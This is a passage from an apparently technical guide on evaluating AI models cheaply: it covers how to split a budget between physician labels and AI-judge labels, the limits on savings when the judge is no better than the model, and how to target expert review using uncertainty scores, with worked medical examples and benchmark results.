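The judge's accuracy matters much more than its price. Starting from the original judge, cutting the price tenfold lowers the standard error by only 0.1 points, while halving the disagreement rate lowers it by 0.5. The company could pay ten times as much for a judge that disagreed with physicians half as often and do just as well. Once judge labels are cheap, nearly all the remaining variance comes from measuring the judge's errors on a small number of physician labels, so cutting the price further does little. Even a free judge that disagreed with physicians 10% of the time would leave a standard error of 2.0 points.

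In the bottom right cell, the company shouldn't buy the judge at all. If it followed the formula, it would send half of the answers to physicians and get a standard error of 2.94 points, compared with 2.90 using physicians alone.

Across the top two rows of the table, the best number of physician labels ranges only from 212 to 245, while the best number of judge labels ranges from about 1,500 to 13,400. So if judge labels are very cheap, a company that knows little about its judge can still be fairly sure how many physician labels to buy.

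### Starting from a target precision

Sometimes a team knows how precise its estimate must be and wants to buy as few expert labels as possible. Kim starts from n*, the number of expert labels that the team would need without a judge. The mixed design must have the same variance, so

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − ρ²)]

Solving for the number of expert labels gives

n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

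In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R², the estimate of ρ² from earlier data, is 0.7. With 2,000 judge labels, the team needs only 65 expert labels. More judge labels would help very little, because n cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

Extra judge labels save more expert labels when the judge is better. In Kim's comparison for n* = 100, going from 200 to 400 judge labels reduces the number of expert labels needed from 33 to 25 when R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when R² is 0.1.

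Many pairs of N and n satisfy Kim's formula, and the square-root rule gives the cheapest one. At the medical company's prices, 65 physician labels and 2,000 judge labels cost $1,700. Buying 70 physician labels and 1,000 judge labels gives the same precision for $1,600. Getting that precision from physician labels alone would cost $4,000.

The value of n* depends on what the company wants to learn. Suppose it promised an acceptance rate of at least 75%, the true rate is 70%, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the calculation. The standard error can be at most 5 points divided by 2.8 (the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance), or about 1.8 points. With physician labels alone, the company would need 660 labels, costing $13,200.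 With the judge and power tuning, the cheapest design uses about 315 physician labels and 3,640 judge labels and costs about $7,000.

The company's $5,000 therefore isn't enough for this test, however it divides the money. The best mixture would detect the shortfall about 66% of the time, compared with 41% for physicians alone.

Comparing two models takes more labels, because both estimates contain error. If each model has the variance and ρ² of the example, detecting a 5-point difference between them takes about 565 physician labels per model, even with unlimited judge labels. Chen and colleagues also cover paired designs, in which both models answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference between their labels on each question. The saving then depends on how well the judge's differences correlate with the physicians'. A judge could be good at telling acceptable answers from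 unacceptable ones but poor at noticing which of two similar answers is better, or the other way around.

### Where the inputs come from

All these formulas need Var(H) and either D or ρ², which the company can't know until it has some expert labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions. In a *burn-in*, experts label every item in the first batch (200 items in their experiments), and the results determine the rate for the rest. In *transfer*, the inputs come from a related dataset that already has expert labels, such as comparisons between other models. Transfer gave larger improvements in their tests. A poor match between the datasets can make the design less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction still uses new expert labels.

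The burn-in labels also count toward the final result. The procedure averages the experts' burn-in labels, computes a corrected estimate from the later items, and combines the two, giving more weight to the one with less variance. This works well with a large budget, but in the medical example, rating 200 answers with both physicians and the judge costs $4,040, and the final standard error would be about 2.7 points.

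With so little money, the company can do better by using the burn-in labels to correct the judge. It would spend the remaining $960 on judge labels for 4,800 new answers and correct their average with the gap measured on the first 200, giving a standard error of 2.3 points. The company still mustn't tune the judge on those 200 answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate the judge on the burn-in labels, but this is safe because they measure its errors only on later items. Sui and colleagues are stricter, spending a small part of the budget on a preliminary sample and leaving it out of the final analysis.

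Chen and colleagues show how to compute ρ² from a judge's published sensitivity and specificity and a guess at the acceptance rate. The medical judge's sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 73%, with an acceptance rate of 70%, give a ρ² of 0.57. With the same error rates and an acceptance rate of 90%, ρ² is 0.50. When planning for a better or worse model, it is therefore safer to reuse the sensitivity and specificity than ρ² itself.

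With a fixed budget, a bad guess about the judge's disagreement rate raises the standard error only slightly. If the company sent physicians twice or half the recommended share of its answers while spending the same total, the standard error would rise from 2.21 to 2.26 points. A pilot study of just 100 answers would usually put the disagreement rate between 4% and 16%. Even at those extremes, the share of answers sent to physicians would be within a factor of two of the best one.

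Overestimating R² matters more when the company has a precision target. Kim warns that a pilot can overestimate R² because it is small, because the prediction model overfits, or because its items don't represent the full evaluation. Suppose the company plans for an R² of 0.7 and buys 65 physician labels and 2,000 judge labels, but the true value is 0.57. The result will be as precise as 145 physician labels, not the 200 it planned for. A properly computed interval will still be valid, but wider than planned. Kim suggests calculating n with a deliberately low R², or over a range of plausible values. Planning for 0.5 instead of 0.7 would raise the number of physician labels from 65 to 106.

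### When the supply of answers is limited

The square-root rule assumes that the company can always find another answer to label. Angelopoulos and colleagues met this condition by reusing items from their datasets, and they left limited pools to future work. Survey statisticians already had a simple solution for limited pools. Erdem notes that the best size for the cheap sample can exceed the whole population, and that the surveyor should then take the cheap measurement on every member. The rest of the money goes to experts.

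Suppose the company has only 1,000 answers, far fewer than the 2,370 that the rule gives. It would spend $200 on judge ratings for all of them and the other $4,800 on 240 physician labels. If the 1,000 answers are a sample of what the model will tell future patients, the standard error is 2.3 points. If they are a fixed benchmark and the company cares only about the score on those answers, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, because the term Var(H)/N drops out of the variance.

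A limited pool also raises the number of expert labels needed to reach a target. With a pool of 2,000 answers, the test of the 75% promise would require 348 physician labels instead of 315. Chen and colleagues wrote their formula for cases like this, in which an experiment fixes the number of items, such as the cells captured in a laboratory assay. They count the expert-labeled items separately from the unlabeled pool. With only 400 unlabeled answers, the formula gives 490 physician labels, more than the number of answers in the pool. The company would do better to collect more answers first. They cost very little to generate, although realistic patient questions may be harder to find.

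## How much expert work can cheap labels save?

With 200 physician labels and 2,000 judge labels, the company's tuned estimate is as precise as 412 physician labels alone. Buying more judge labels would improve it only slightly. The variance of the tuned estimate is Var(H) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving Var(H) × (1 − ρ²)/n, which is the variance of an average of n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels. So even unlimited judge labels can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

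For the medical judge, ρ² is 0.57 and the ceiling is 2.3, so 200 physician labels can never do the work of more than about 467. The share of expert labels that an unlimited supply of judge labels saves is simply ρ²:

| Correlation (ρ) | Expert labels saved (ρ²) | Largest multiple of the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 |

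A company that hopes to replace nine out of ten physician labels needs a judge whose verdicts correlate with the physicians' at about 0.95.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how high the correlation can be when the model under evaluation is new and possibly better than any available judge. They first showed that no correction can beat the ceiling, as Chen and colleagues later did for large samples. With yes-or-no labels, three numbers fully describe the situation: the model's success rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Answers with both labels provide information about all three, while answers with only a judge label show only how often the judge accepts. Dorner and colleagues used this information to compute the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator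 can have, and found that it exactly equals the variance of optimally tuned PPI.

The result applies to unbiased methods that use only the labels, when experts review a random sample. A method that also used the answers' content could do better, for instance by learning that the judge is unreliable on questions about dosage.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. Such a judge can at most double the effective sample size.

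A short calculation shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model fails on a share f of the questions, less than half, and the judge is wrong about a share e of the answers. The correlation is highest when the judge catches every bad answer and all its mistakes are good answers that it rejects. It then rejects a share f + e of the answers, of which only f are bad. Putting these shares into the formula for ρ gives

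largest possible 1/(1 − ρ²) = (1 − f) × (1 + f/e)

If the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, f/e is at most 1 and the whole expression stays below 2. At least half of the judge's rejections are then false alarms, even in this best case. The formula gives these ceilings:

| Model fails on | Judge wrong on 10% | Judge wrong on 5% | Judge wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers | 2.8 | 4.9 | 21.7 |
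| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The medical judge can more than double the effective sample size because it errs on 10% of answers while the model fails on 30%. The factor is 2.3 rather than 2.8 because most of the judge's errors are accepting bad answers. If the company improves its model until only 5% of the answers are bad, a judge that is still wrong 10% of the time can raise the effective sample size by at most about 40%.

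The limit is much lower when the model gets right everything the judge would get right and more. On a test with two possible answers per question, where the judge marks the model's answers against its own, the judge makes the same mistake whenever the model is wrong. It therefore marks all the model's wrong answers as correct and rejects only right ones. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can't increase the effective sample size by more than 12.5%.

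### What happened on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling for real models from the correlation between true scores and judge scores. In one test, they took the ten best models from a public leaderboard in July 2024, added others, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The ceiling was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

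They also used MT-Bench, a set of prompts for which experts had compared the responses of six chatbots. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ceiling came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates. A 2026 judge makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, and the 2026 models it evaluates also fail less often. A more serious reservation is that MMLU is an unfavorable test for judges, because the judge has to solve each question itself, without a reference answer or other help.

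### Why high agreement is not enough

Agreement rates are the usual evidence that a judge is good, but they determine neither the savings nor the ranking of models. Suppose the improved medical model succeeds on 95% of questions and the judge still agrees with physicians on 90% of answers. It can no longer wrongly accept 8% of them, because only 5% are bad. Say that it now wrongly rejects 8% and wrongly accepts 2%:

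| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician accepts | 87% | 8% | 95% |
| Physician rejects | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Total | 89% | 11% | 100% |

The covariance is 0.87 − 0.95 × 0.89 = 0.0245, and the variances are 0.0475 for the physicians and 0.0979 for the judge. So ρ² is about 0.13 and the ceiling is 1.15, which means that 200 physician labels combined with the judge can give at most the precision of 230 physician labels alone. In the original example, which had the same 90% agreement, they could give the precision of up to 467. At the company's prices and with the best split of the budget, using the judge lowers the cost of a given precision by 6% here, compared with 47% in the original example.

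High agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all answers are good. If the model succeeded 94.7% of the time, a program that accepted 94.7% of answers at random would agree with physicians 90% of the time. Its average would be unbiased, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the physicians' and would save no expert work. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

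Savings can fall even when agreement rises. If the judge kept its original sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 73% on the improved model, it would agree with physicians on 96% of answers instead of 90%. But its ceiling on savings would drop from 2.3 to 1.7, because almost all of the variation it has to predict would come from bad answers, which it judges less reliably.

Dorner and colleagues suggest *balanced agreement*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as a more informative figure. If BA is the balanced agreement and b the model's success rate, a judge with a BA above one half satisfies

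4b(1 − b)(2BA − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ 2BA − 1

In the experiments, the true savings were usually much closer to the lower limit. A company with a pilot sample can compute ρ² directly from it instead of using these limits.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. At 90% agreement, the judge's bias can be anything from −10 to +10 points, and it can differ between models. Without further assumptions, the company could trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their true scores were more than 20 points apart. For a gap of 2 points, it would need agreement above 99% on both models.

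Scoring models against a judge's answers can reverse their true ranking. Suppose the judge scores 80% on a test with two possible answers per question. Model A scores 85%, model B scores 90%, and both get right everything the judge does. A matches the judge on 95% of questions, made up of the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. B matches on only 90%, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model.

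A less accurate judge can rank models better if its mistakes are unrelated to the models' performance. In another experiment on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used an artificial judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was right 79% of the time but scrambled the order of the top ten models.

### Savings in practice

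Machine-learning researchers measured such savings well before AI judges became common. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined human ratings with automatic metrics, which are formulas that score a text, for example by its overlap with a reference text. Its estimator is essentially the tuned one, and it cut the cost of evaluating summarization and question answering by only 7% to 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3.

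They blamed both the metrics and the instructions given to human raters. Unclear instructions make raters disagree with each other, and no metric can predict random disagreement. A company whose physicians have no shared standard for an acceptable answer would have the same problem with any judge.

Later work that Dorner and colleagues reviewed used AI judges and did somewhat better, but its gains in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

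Results in two reports from Amazon fall in the same range. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) evaluated product search by the share of the first four results that are relevant to the shopper's query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a standard error of 4.45 points from 30 human-labeled queries alone. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50, and using the smaller Claude 3 Haiku instead lowered it to 3.86. Both models are from 2024.

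Adding Sonnet's judgments to 30 human labels raised the effective sample size to about 48, and adding Haiku's raised it to about 40. Sonnet's judgments cost $946 and Haiku's $79, or about $51 and $8 per additional label's worth of precision. Most of that spending was unnecessary, because Divekar found that the gains leveled off at about 100 judged queries per human-labeled one. Judging 3,000 queries for the 30 labeled ones would have cost a twentieth as much.

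The exact size of the gain is doubtful. A table in the full paper gives Sonnet's standard error as 3.45 with 300 judged queries, 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000, which is no better than human labels alone. In theory, extra judge labels should not make a well-tuned estimate worse. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, because the paper's plots use only 50 random draws of the human-labeled set, enough to estimate a standard error only to within about 10%.

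Amazon also used the method to choose between three versions of a live search system, with 100 queries labeled by humans and about 8,400 scored by the judge. The estimate was highest for a version that rewrote customers' queries, and this version raised daily sales by about 4% in a live test. The judge alone couldn't separate the versions because it overrated all of them. But with the 100 human labels alone, the winning version already scored 4 to 5 points higher than the existing system. The result is therefore stronger evidence for correcting the judge than for using it to save labels.

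The broadest comparison comes from machine translation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six datasets from a yearly translation competition. The task was to tell which of two translation systems is better. For every pair of systems, they correlated the difference between the human scores on each text with the difference between the metric's scores, and squared the result. Averaged over all pairs, this gives the share of human labels that the metric saves:

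| Metric | Human labels saved, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Best metric on each dataset | 9% to 19% |
| GEMBA, which asks a language model to grade translations | 6% to 9% (three datasets) |
| BLEU, which counts overlapping words | 0.3% to 4% |

Gao and colleagues checked the calculation by drawing repeated samples and counting how many human labels a test needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Metrics with a higher calculated share saved more labels in these trials, and the correlations between calculated share and labels saved ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA without any human labels, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

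The savings are small partly because differences between systems are hard to predict. Across the six datasets, the metrics' average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.43 with the human scores of a single system, but only 0.17 to 0.25 with the difference between two systems' scores. Two good translations of the same sentence tend to get similar scores, and they may differ in a nuance that the metric misses.

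Giving the two systems different texts to raise the correlation would still be a mistake. It increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, because the difficulty of the texts no longer canceled out.

A metric can also rank systems almost perfectly but save few labels. On the Japanese-to-English data, the systems' average scores from the XLsim metric had a correlation of 0.987 with their average human scores, the highest of all 35 metrics. Yet XLsim saved only 5.6% of human labels, the nineteenth-highest saving. Averaging over a thousand texts removes most of a metric's random errors, but the savings from PPI depend on how well the metric predicts the human score of each text.

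There is little evidence on newer judges. Based on their error rates, the judges in the Chatbot Arena test, which included GPT-5.2, could have saved between 2% and 21% of the human votes, if people and judges each preferred either model about half the time. Judges may do better on medical answers, which are more clearly right or wrong. The best judge in the German clinical study had an agreement score of 0.694, which would imply a ceiling of at least 1.9 if the score were a kappa for yes-or-no verdicts.

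### With only a few dozen expert labels

All these ceilings assume that the company knows the best weight λ. Estimating it from the expert labels adds error. If the scores follow a normal distribution and judge labels are unlimited, this error multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3), so using the judge lowers the variance only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2). With 20 expert labels the threshold is 5.6%, and BLEU's ρ² was below this on all six translation datasets. With 200 labels the threshold is 0.5%, which almost any judge exceeds.

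A greater danger is that the estimate looks more precise than it is. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, with 20 human labels and 800 items that had only metric scores. A test at the 5% level should wrongly declare the first system better in 5% of cases. The standard test based on PPI did so in 10.4% of cases when the metric's correlation with the human scores was 0.7 and the scores were normally distributed. With more extreme scores, the rate reached 12.3%. At a correlation of 0.3, the rate was between 6.9% and 8.8%. The error rate of the ordinary test on human labels alone never exceeded 5.9%.

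The main cause was that the test estimated variances and covariances from so few labels. When Gao and colleagues gave the test the true values, the error rate was between 4.1% and 5.2%. In practice nobody knows these values, and a small sample can by chance make the judge look more closely correlated with the experts than it is. The method then subtracts too much from the variance, so the interval is too narrow.

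For comparisons between two systems, Gao and colleagues offer a *permutation test*, which avoids the normal approximation. It randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each item, recomputes the estimate, including λ, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the observed difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the simulations, the test's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.1% with 20 labels. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it detects real differences somewhat less often than the standard test.

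The permutation test doesn't directly give an interval for a single model's acceptance rate. To get one, a company still has to fix λ in advance, or it can report the physicians' average alone if the judge's correlation is low. With so few labels, the estimate will be imprecise even if the company uses the judge. At the medical judge's ceiling of 2.3, 30 physician labels give the same precision as 70 would alone, which leaves a standard error of about 5.5 points.

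### Ways around the limit

Dorner and colleagues point out that their factor of two applies only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. Judging is often easier. A judge that has a physician's reference answer or a list of required warnings may catch errors it would have made itself. They show that if the judge errs a fraction ε as often as the model fails, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, or to 4 for a judge that errs half as often. The actual gain may be smaller, depending on which mistakes the judge makes. To keep the limit at 4, the judge also has to improve as the model does. It can be wrong on 15% of answers when the model fails on 30%, but on only 1% when the model fails on 2%.

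The company can also ask the judge for a probability instead of a verdict. In the medical example, the judge accepts 76% of all answers, and physicians accept 89% of those. Suppose the judge gives a high probability to 60% of all answers, and physicians accept 97% of these. It gives a lower probability to the other 16%, and physicians accept 61% of them. If the company replaces each verdict with the physicians' acceptance rate for that group of answers, ρ² rises from 0.57 to 0.65 and the ceiling from 2.3 to 2.8, with no change in the judge's ability.

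Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each model's answer. The savings increased for every model, but the ceiling stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. They also proved that the factor-of-two limit holds for graded scores under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy.

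Finally, the limit assumes that every answer is equally likely to reach an expert. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics, and the company could rely on it more there. This was rare on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the ceiling stayed below two in all 57 subjects. When those two models judged GPT-4, the ceiling exceeded two in six subjects for Claude and one for Llama. But these figures only measure how much the judge adds within each subject, not what the company could gain by sending physicians more of the answers on which the judge is likely to be wrong.

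## Which items should the expert see?

When a physician checks the kind of answer that the judge almost always gets right, the company usually learns nothing new. Suppose the company can sort its answers in advance into two equal groups. The judge disagrees with physicians on 2% of the easy answers, such as those about sunscreen, and on 18% of the hard ones, such as those about drug interactions. The overall disagreement rate is still 10%, so if the company sends easy and hard answers to physicians at the same rate, the best rate is still about 9.5%. The company can do better by sending more of the hard answers and fewer of the easy ones.

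### Neyman allocation

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman worked out how a survey should divide a fixed number of interviews among groups. Under *Neyman allocation*, each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the measured quantity within that group.

The reason is that each extra interview in a group helps less than the one before. If a group makes up a share W of the population and has a standard deviation S, and the surveyor interviews n of its members, the group adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall average. One more interview lowers this by about W²S²/n². If an extra interview would help more in one group than in another, the surveyor should move interviews there. The gains are equal across groups when n is proportional to W × S.

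The company's physicians measure the gap between their verdict and the judge's. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation of this gap is roughly the square root of the disagreement rate, which is 0.14 for easy answers and 0.42 for hard ones. The two groups are the same size, so physicians should read three times as many hard answers as easy ones, even though disagreements are nine times as common among the hard answers.

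Prices can differ too. If a hard answer took a physician twice as long and cost $40, the company would divide each group's share by the square root of its price, and the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.1.

### A rule for single answers

Many judges can give a separate probability of error for each answer, so the review policy can be finer than a split into two groups. For a given number of answers, the policy affects the earlier variance formula for weighted labels only through the average of u(x)/π(x), the conditional error divided by the chance of review. A small increase in π(x) lowers this term at a rate of u(x)/π(x)² and uses the same amount of the expert budget for every answer. As in Neyman's argument, the best policy makes these rates equal, so π(x) must be proportional to √u(x).

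That leaves the overall scale, which depends on prices. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the best policy, as long as no probability exceeds 1, is

π(x) = √[ (c_g/c_h) × u(x) / (Var(H) − D) ]

This is the square-root rule for a single rate, with u(x) replacing the overall disagreement rate D in the numerator. In the example, the $5,000 covers about 2,620 answers, and physicians read about 4% of the easy ones (56) and 13% of the hard ones (168).

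Choosing the answers well lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.0, a smaller gain than the correction gave when it lowered the error from 2.9 to 2.2. The correction raises the effective sample size from 250 physician labels to 430, and choosing the answers well raises it further, to about 525.

If the formula gives a probability above 1, the answer always goes to an expert, and the company has to recalculate the scale for the remaining answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this with a simple numerical search. With this judge and a cost ratio of 0.01, the probability never reaches 1, but sending every answer of one kind to an expert can make a bad judge useful. Suppose the judge instead disagreed with physicians on 2% of easy answers and 44% of hard ones, or 23% overall. With a single rate for all answers, the company should drop this judge. With separate rates, it would send physicians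 every hard answer and 23% of the easy ones, and the standard error would be 2.5 points instead of 2.9.

### What the weights do

The physicians' labels now overrepresent hard answers. Suppose the judge's bias is 1.2 points on easy answers and 10.8 on hard ones, which still averages 6 points across all answers. A plain average over the 224 labeled answers would give a bias of 8.4 points, so the company would estimate an acceptance rate of 67.6% instead of 70%.

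Inverse-probability weighting removes this distortion, even if the company is completely wrong about which answers are hard. Each easy answer a physician reads counts about 23 times, and each hard one about 8 times.

One disagreement on an easy answer therefore moves the estimate by 0.9 points, while one on a hard answer moves it by 0.3. Much smaller probabilities would again make the estimate unstable.

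### How much targeting can save

The gain depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. When judge labels are very cheap, targeting reduces the number of expert labels needed to a fraction (average of √u)²/(average of u) of what a single rate requires. For two groups of equal size and an overall disagreement rate of 10%, this gives:

| Disagreement on easy half | Disagreement on hard half | Expert labels saved by targeting |
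|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 1% |
| 5% | 15% | 7% |
| 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 19.9% | 43% |

Kim found similarly modest savings for groups that differ in R², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge predicts. In one example, 1,000 items are split into two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 expert labels. The design that needs the fewest expert reviews sends experts 6.5% of the first group and 12.1% of the second, or 94 items in all. Kim contrasts it with a design that needs 195, but that design sends experts mostly items from the group that the judge already predicts well. By the same formula, a single rate for both groups would need about 101 reviews, so targeting saves only 7%.

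Across a range of designs, the saving over a single rate reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely exceeded 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. Large differences occur in practice. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects of the task.

### Active statistical inference

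The true u(x) is unknown, so the company needs a substitute. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed using a machine learning model's uncertainty to decide which labels to collect. For numerical scores, they train a second model to predict how far off the first one will be. For yes-or-no labels, they take the first model's probability p that the label is 1 and use 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The method can choose all the items at once, or go through them one by one and retrain the model as labels arrive.

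They proved that the ideal probability is proportional to √u(x), but their practical rule makes it proportional to the uncertainty score itself. For yes-or-no labels, this rule favors uncertain items too strongly. An accurate score is then proportional to u(x), so the average of u(x)/π(x) is the same as with a single rate. In the medical example, physicians would read nine times as many hard answers as easy ones, and the standard error would return to 2.2 points.

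Zrnic and Candès also mix their rule with a uniform one, mainly to avoid probabilities close to zero, but the mixing fixes this problem too. With an even mix, physicians would read 2.3 times as many hard answers as easy ones, close to the ideal ratio of 3, and the standard error would fall to 2.0 again.

They tested the method on datasets where they already had all the labels, and counted how many it needed for a given interval width:

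| Quantity estimated | Labels saved, compared with a single rate | Labels saved, compared with using no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | about 25% | over 85% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | about 25% | over 70% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | over 60% | about 80% |
| Odds ratio linking two properties of proteins | 20% to 25% | over 75% |

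In the Biden survey, the correction saved about 80 of every 100 labels that a survey without predictions would need, and targeting saved about 5 more. In the income data, the correction saved about 50 and targeting about 30. Incomes have no upper limit, so a model can be wrong by far more for some people than for others. Some people also affect the estimated relationship more than others, and the method takes this into account. Yes-or-no verdicts on medical answers are more like the survey data.

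### Tests with AI judges

In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The "expert" was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose label was the majority vote of ten judgments. The cheap judge was Gemma-3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on comparisons between other models. Its predicted probability G served as the cheap judgment, and G(1 − G) measured its uncertainty.

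They set the policy using those other comparisons. The targeted policy needed only about 40% of the budget that the expert alone required to reach a root mean squared error of 5 points. When they kept only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma's certainty was highest and the quarter where it was lowest, the policy needed about 50%.

Targeting contributed more to the second result, even though that result looks worse. On the full set, the targeted policy was only slightly better than the best single rate, so most of the saving came from combining the two judges. On the artificial split, where difficulty varied more, the targeted policy had a much larger advantage over the single rate.

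The gains were smaller with the 200-item burn-in. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena and on attributed question answering, where people judge whether an answer is correct and supported by the document it cites. Both policies consistently beat using expert labels alone, but targeting again did little better than the single rate. The two policies also performed about equally well on ImageNet, a set of labeled images.

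On most of these datasets, an "oracle" policy that used the cheap judge's actual error on each item did far better. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. But no real score could match the oracle, because calculating the judge's error requires already having the expert's verdict. In the medical example, the oracle would cut the standard error to about 0.8 points, but if nothing distinguishes the answers within each half, the 2.0 points from the two-group rule is already the best possible.

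### When the target is not a simple average

Which answers the expert should check also depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose it wants to compare acceptance rates for children and adults, and only a fifth of the questions concern children. The estimate for children will be less precise, so an answer about a child should have a higher chance of review than an equally difficult answer about an adult.

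Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, build this into the choice of items. Their method, OPAL, replaces the fixed relationship between uncertainty and sampling probability with a smooth curve. It works in four steps:

1. A model gives each item an uncertainty score.
2. A formula specific to the target converts the score into the item's expected contribution to the variance.
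3. An optimizer finds the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance, while keeping within the labeling budget and keeping every probability at or below 1.
4. Experts label items drawn with these probabilities, and the weighted correction gives the estimate.

Because a single curve sets the probabilities for neighboring scores, one faulty score affects the policy less than it would if each item's probability were chosen separately. The method works for averages, odds ratios and some rank correlations.

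The main test used 19,596 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The goal was to estimate the odds ratio of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 compared with older patients. The younger group supplied 21% of the X-rays, and the condition was less common in that group (14% compared with 38%). Under the paper's formula, an expert should be about seven times as likely to see a younger patient's X-ray as an older patient's with the same expected error.

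With labels for 10% to 20% of the X-rays, OPAL had an effective sample size nearly three times the number of labels collected. It did better than both sampling at a single rate and sampling in proportion to uncertainty. Its estimates also varied less from sample to sample.

The learned curve may not explain all of OPAL's advantage, because OPAL could also shift labels toward the younger patients, whereas the uncertainty-based method divided its labels between the age groups by size. The same issue arises in a second test, on 932 breast cancer cases, where Ma and Candès estimated how the odds of an aggressive subtype differ between Black and white women. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty gained almost nothing over using the labels alone, while OPAL still helped. Ma and Candès acknowledge that a different split between the groups might have improved the uncertainty-based method, but a researcher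 would have to choose that split before seeing the results.

The classifier in that test was right about 80% of the time, about as often as always predicting "no" would have been, since 83% of the women in the dataset did not have the subtype. OPAL's gain suggests that a poor classifier can still help if the sampling rule suits the target.

The best items to label depend on what is being estimated. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, studied how outreach to homeless people affects their progress toward housing, which experts can judge from caseworkers' notes. The records most worth labeling are those where the outcome is hard to predict and the person received an unusual amount of outreach for someone in their situation. These records carry a lot of weight in the estimate because few similar people received that amount of outreach. After experts label a random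 first batch, the method estimates how predictable the outcomes are and how unusual the outreach was, then chooses the second batch. Across simulated, retail and outreach data, it needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same interval width.

A company may instead want to know how closely its judge agrees with physicians. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, proposes seven ways to choose items for experts when estimating this agreement. The best made the estimate up to 41% more precise than random selection did.

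### When the judge is confidently wrong

All these methods rely on a score for how likely the judge is to be wrong. If the score is misleading, the estimate remains unbiased but can be less precise than with a single rate. Suppose the company sends physicians 4.3% of the answers it believes are easy and 12.8% of those it believes are hard. The table shows the standard error for different true disagreement rates. In the last column, the company moves both rates halfway toward their average, to 6.4% and 10.7%:

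| True disagreement ("easy" / "hard") | Single rate | Targeted rates | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 18% (scores are right) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% / 10% (scores are useless) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
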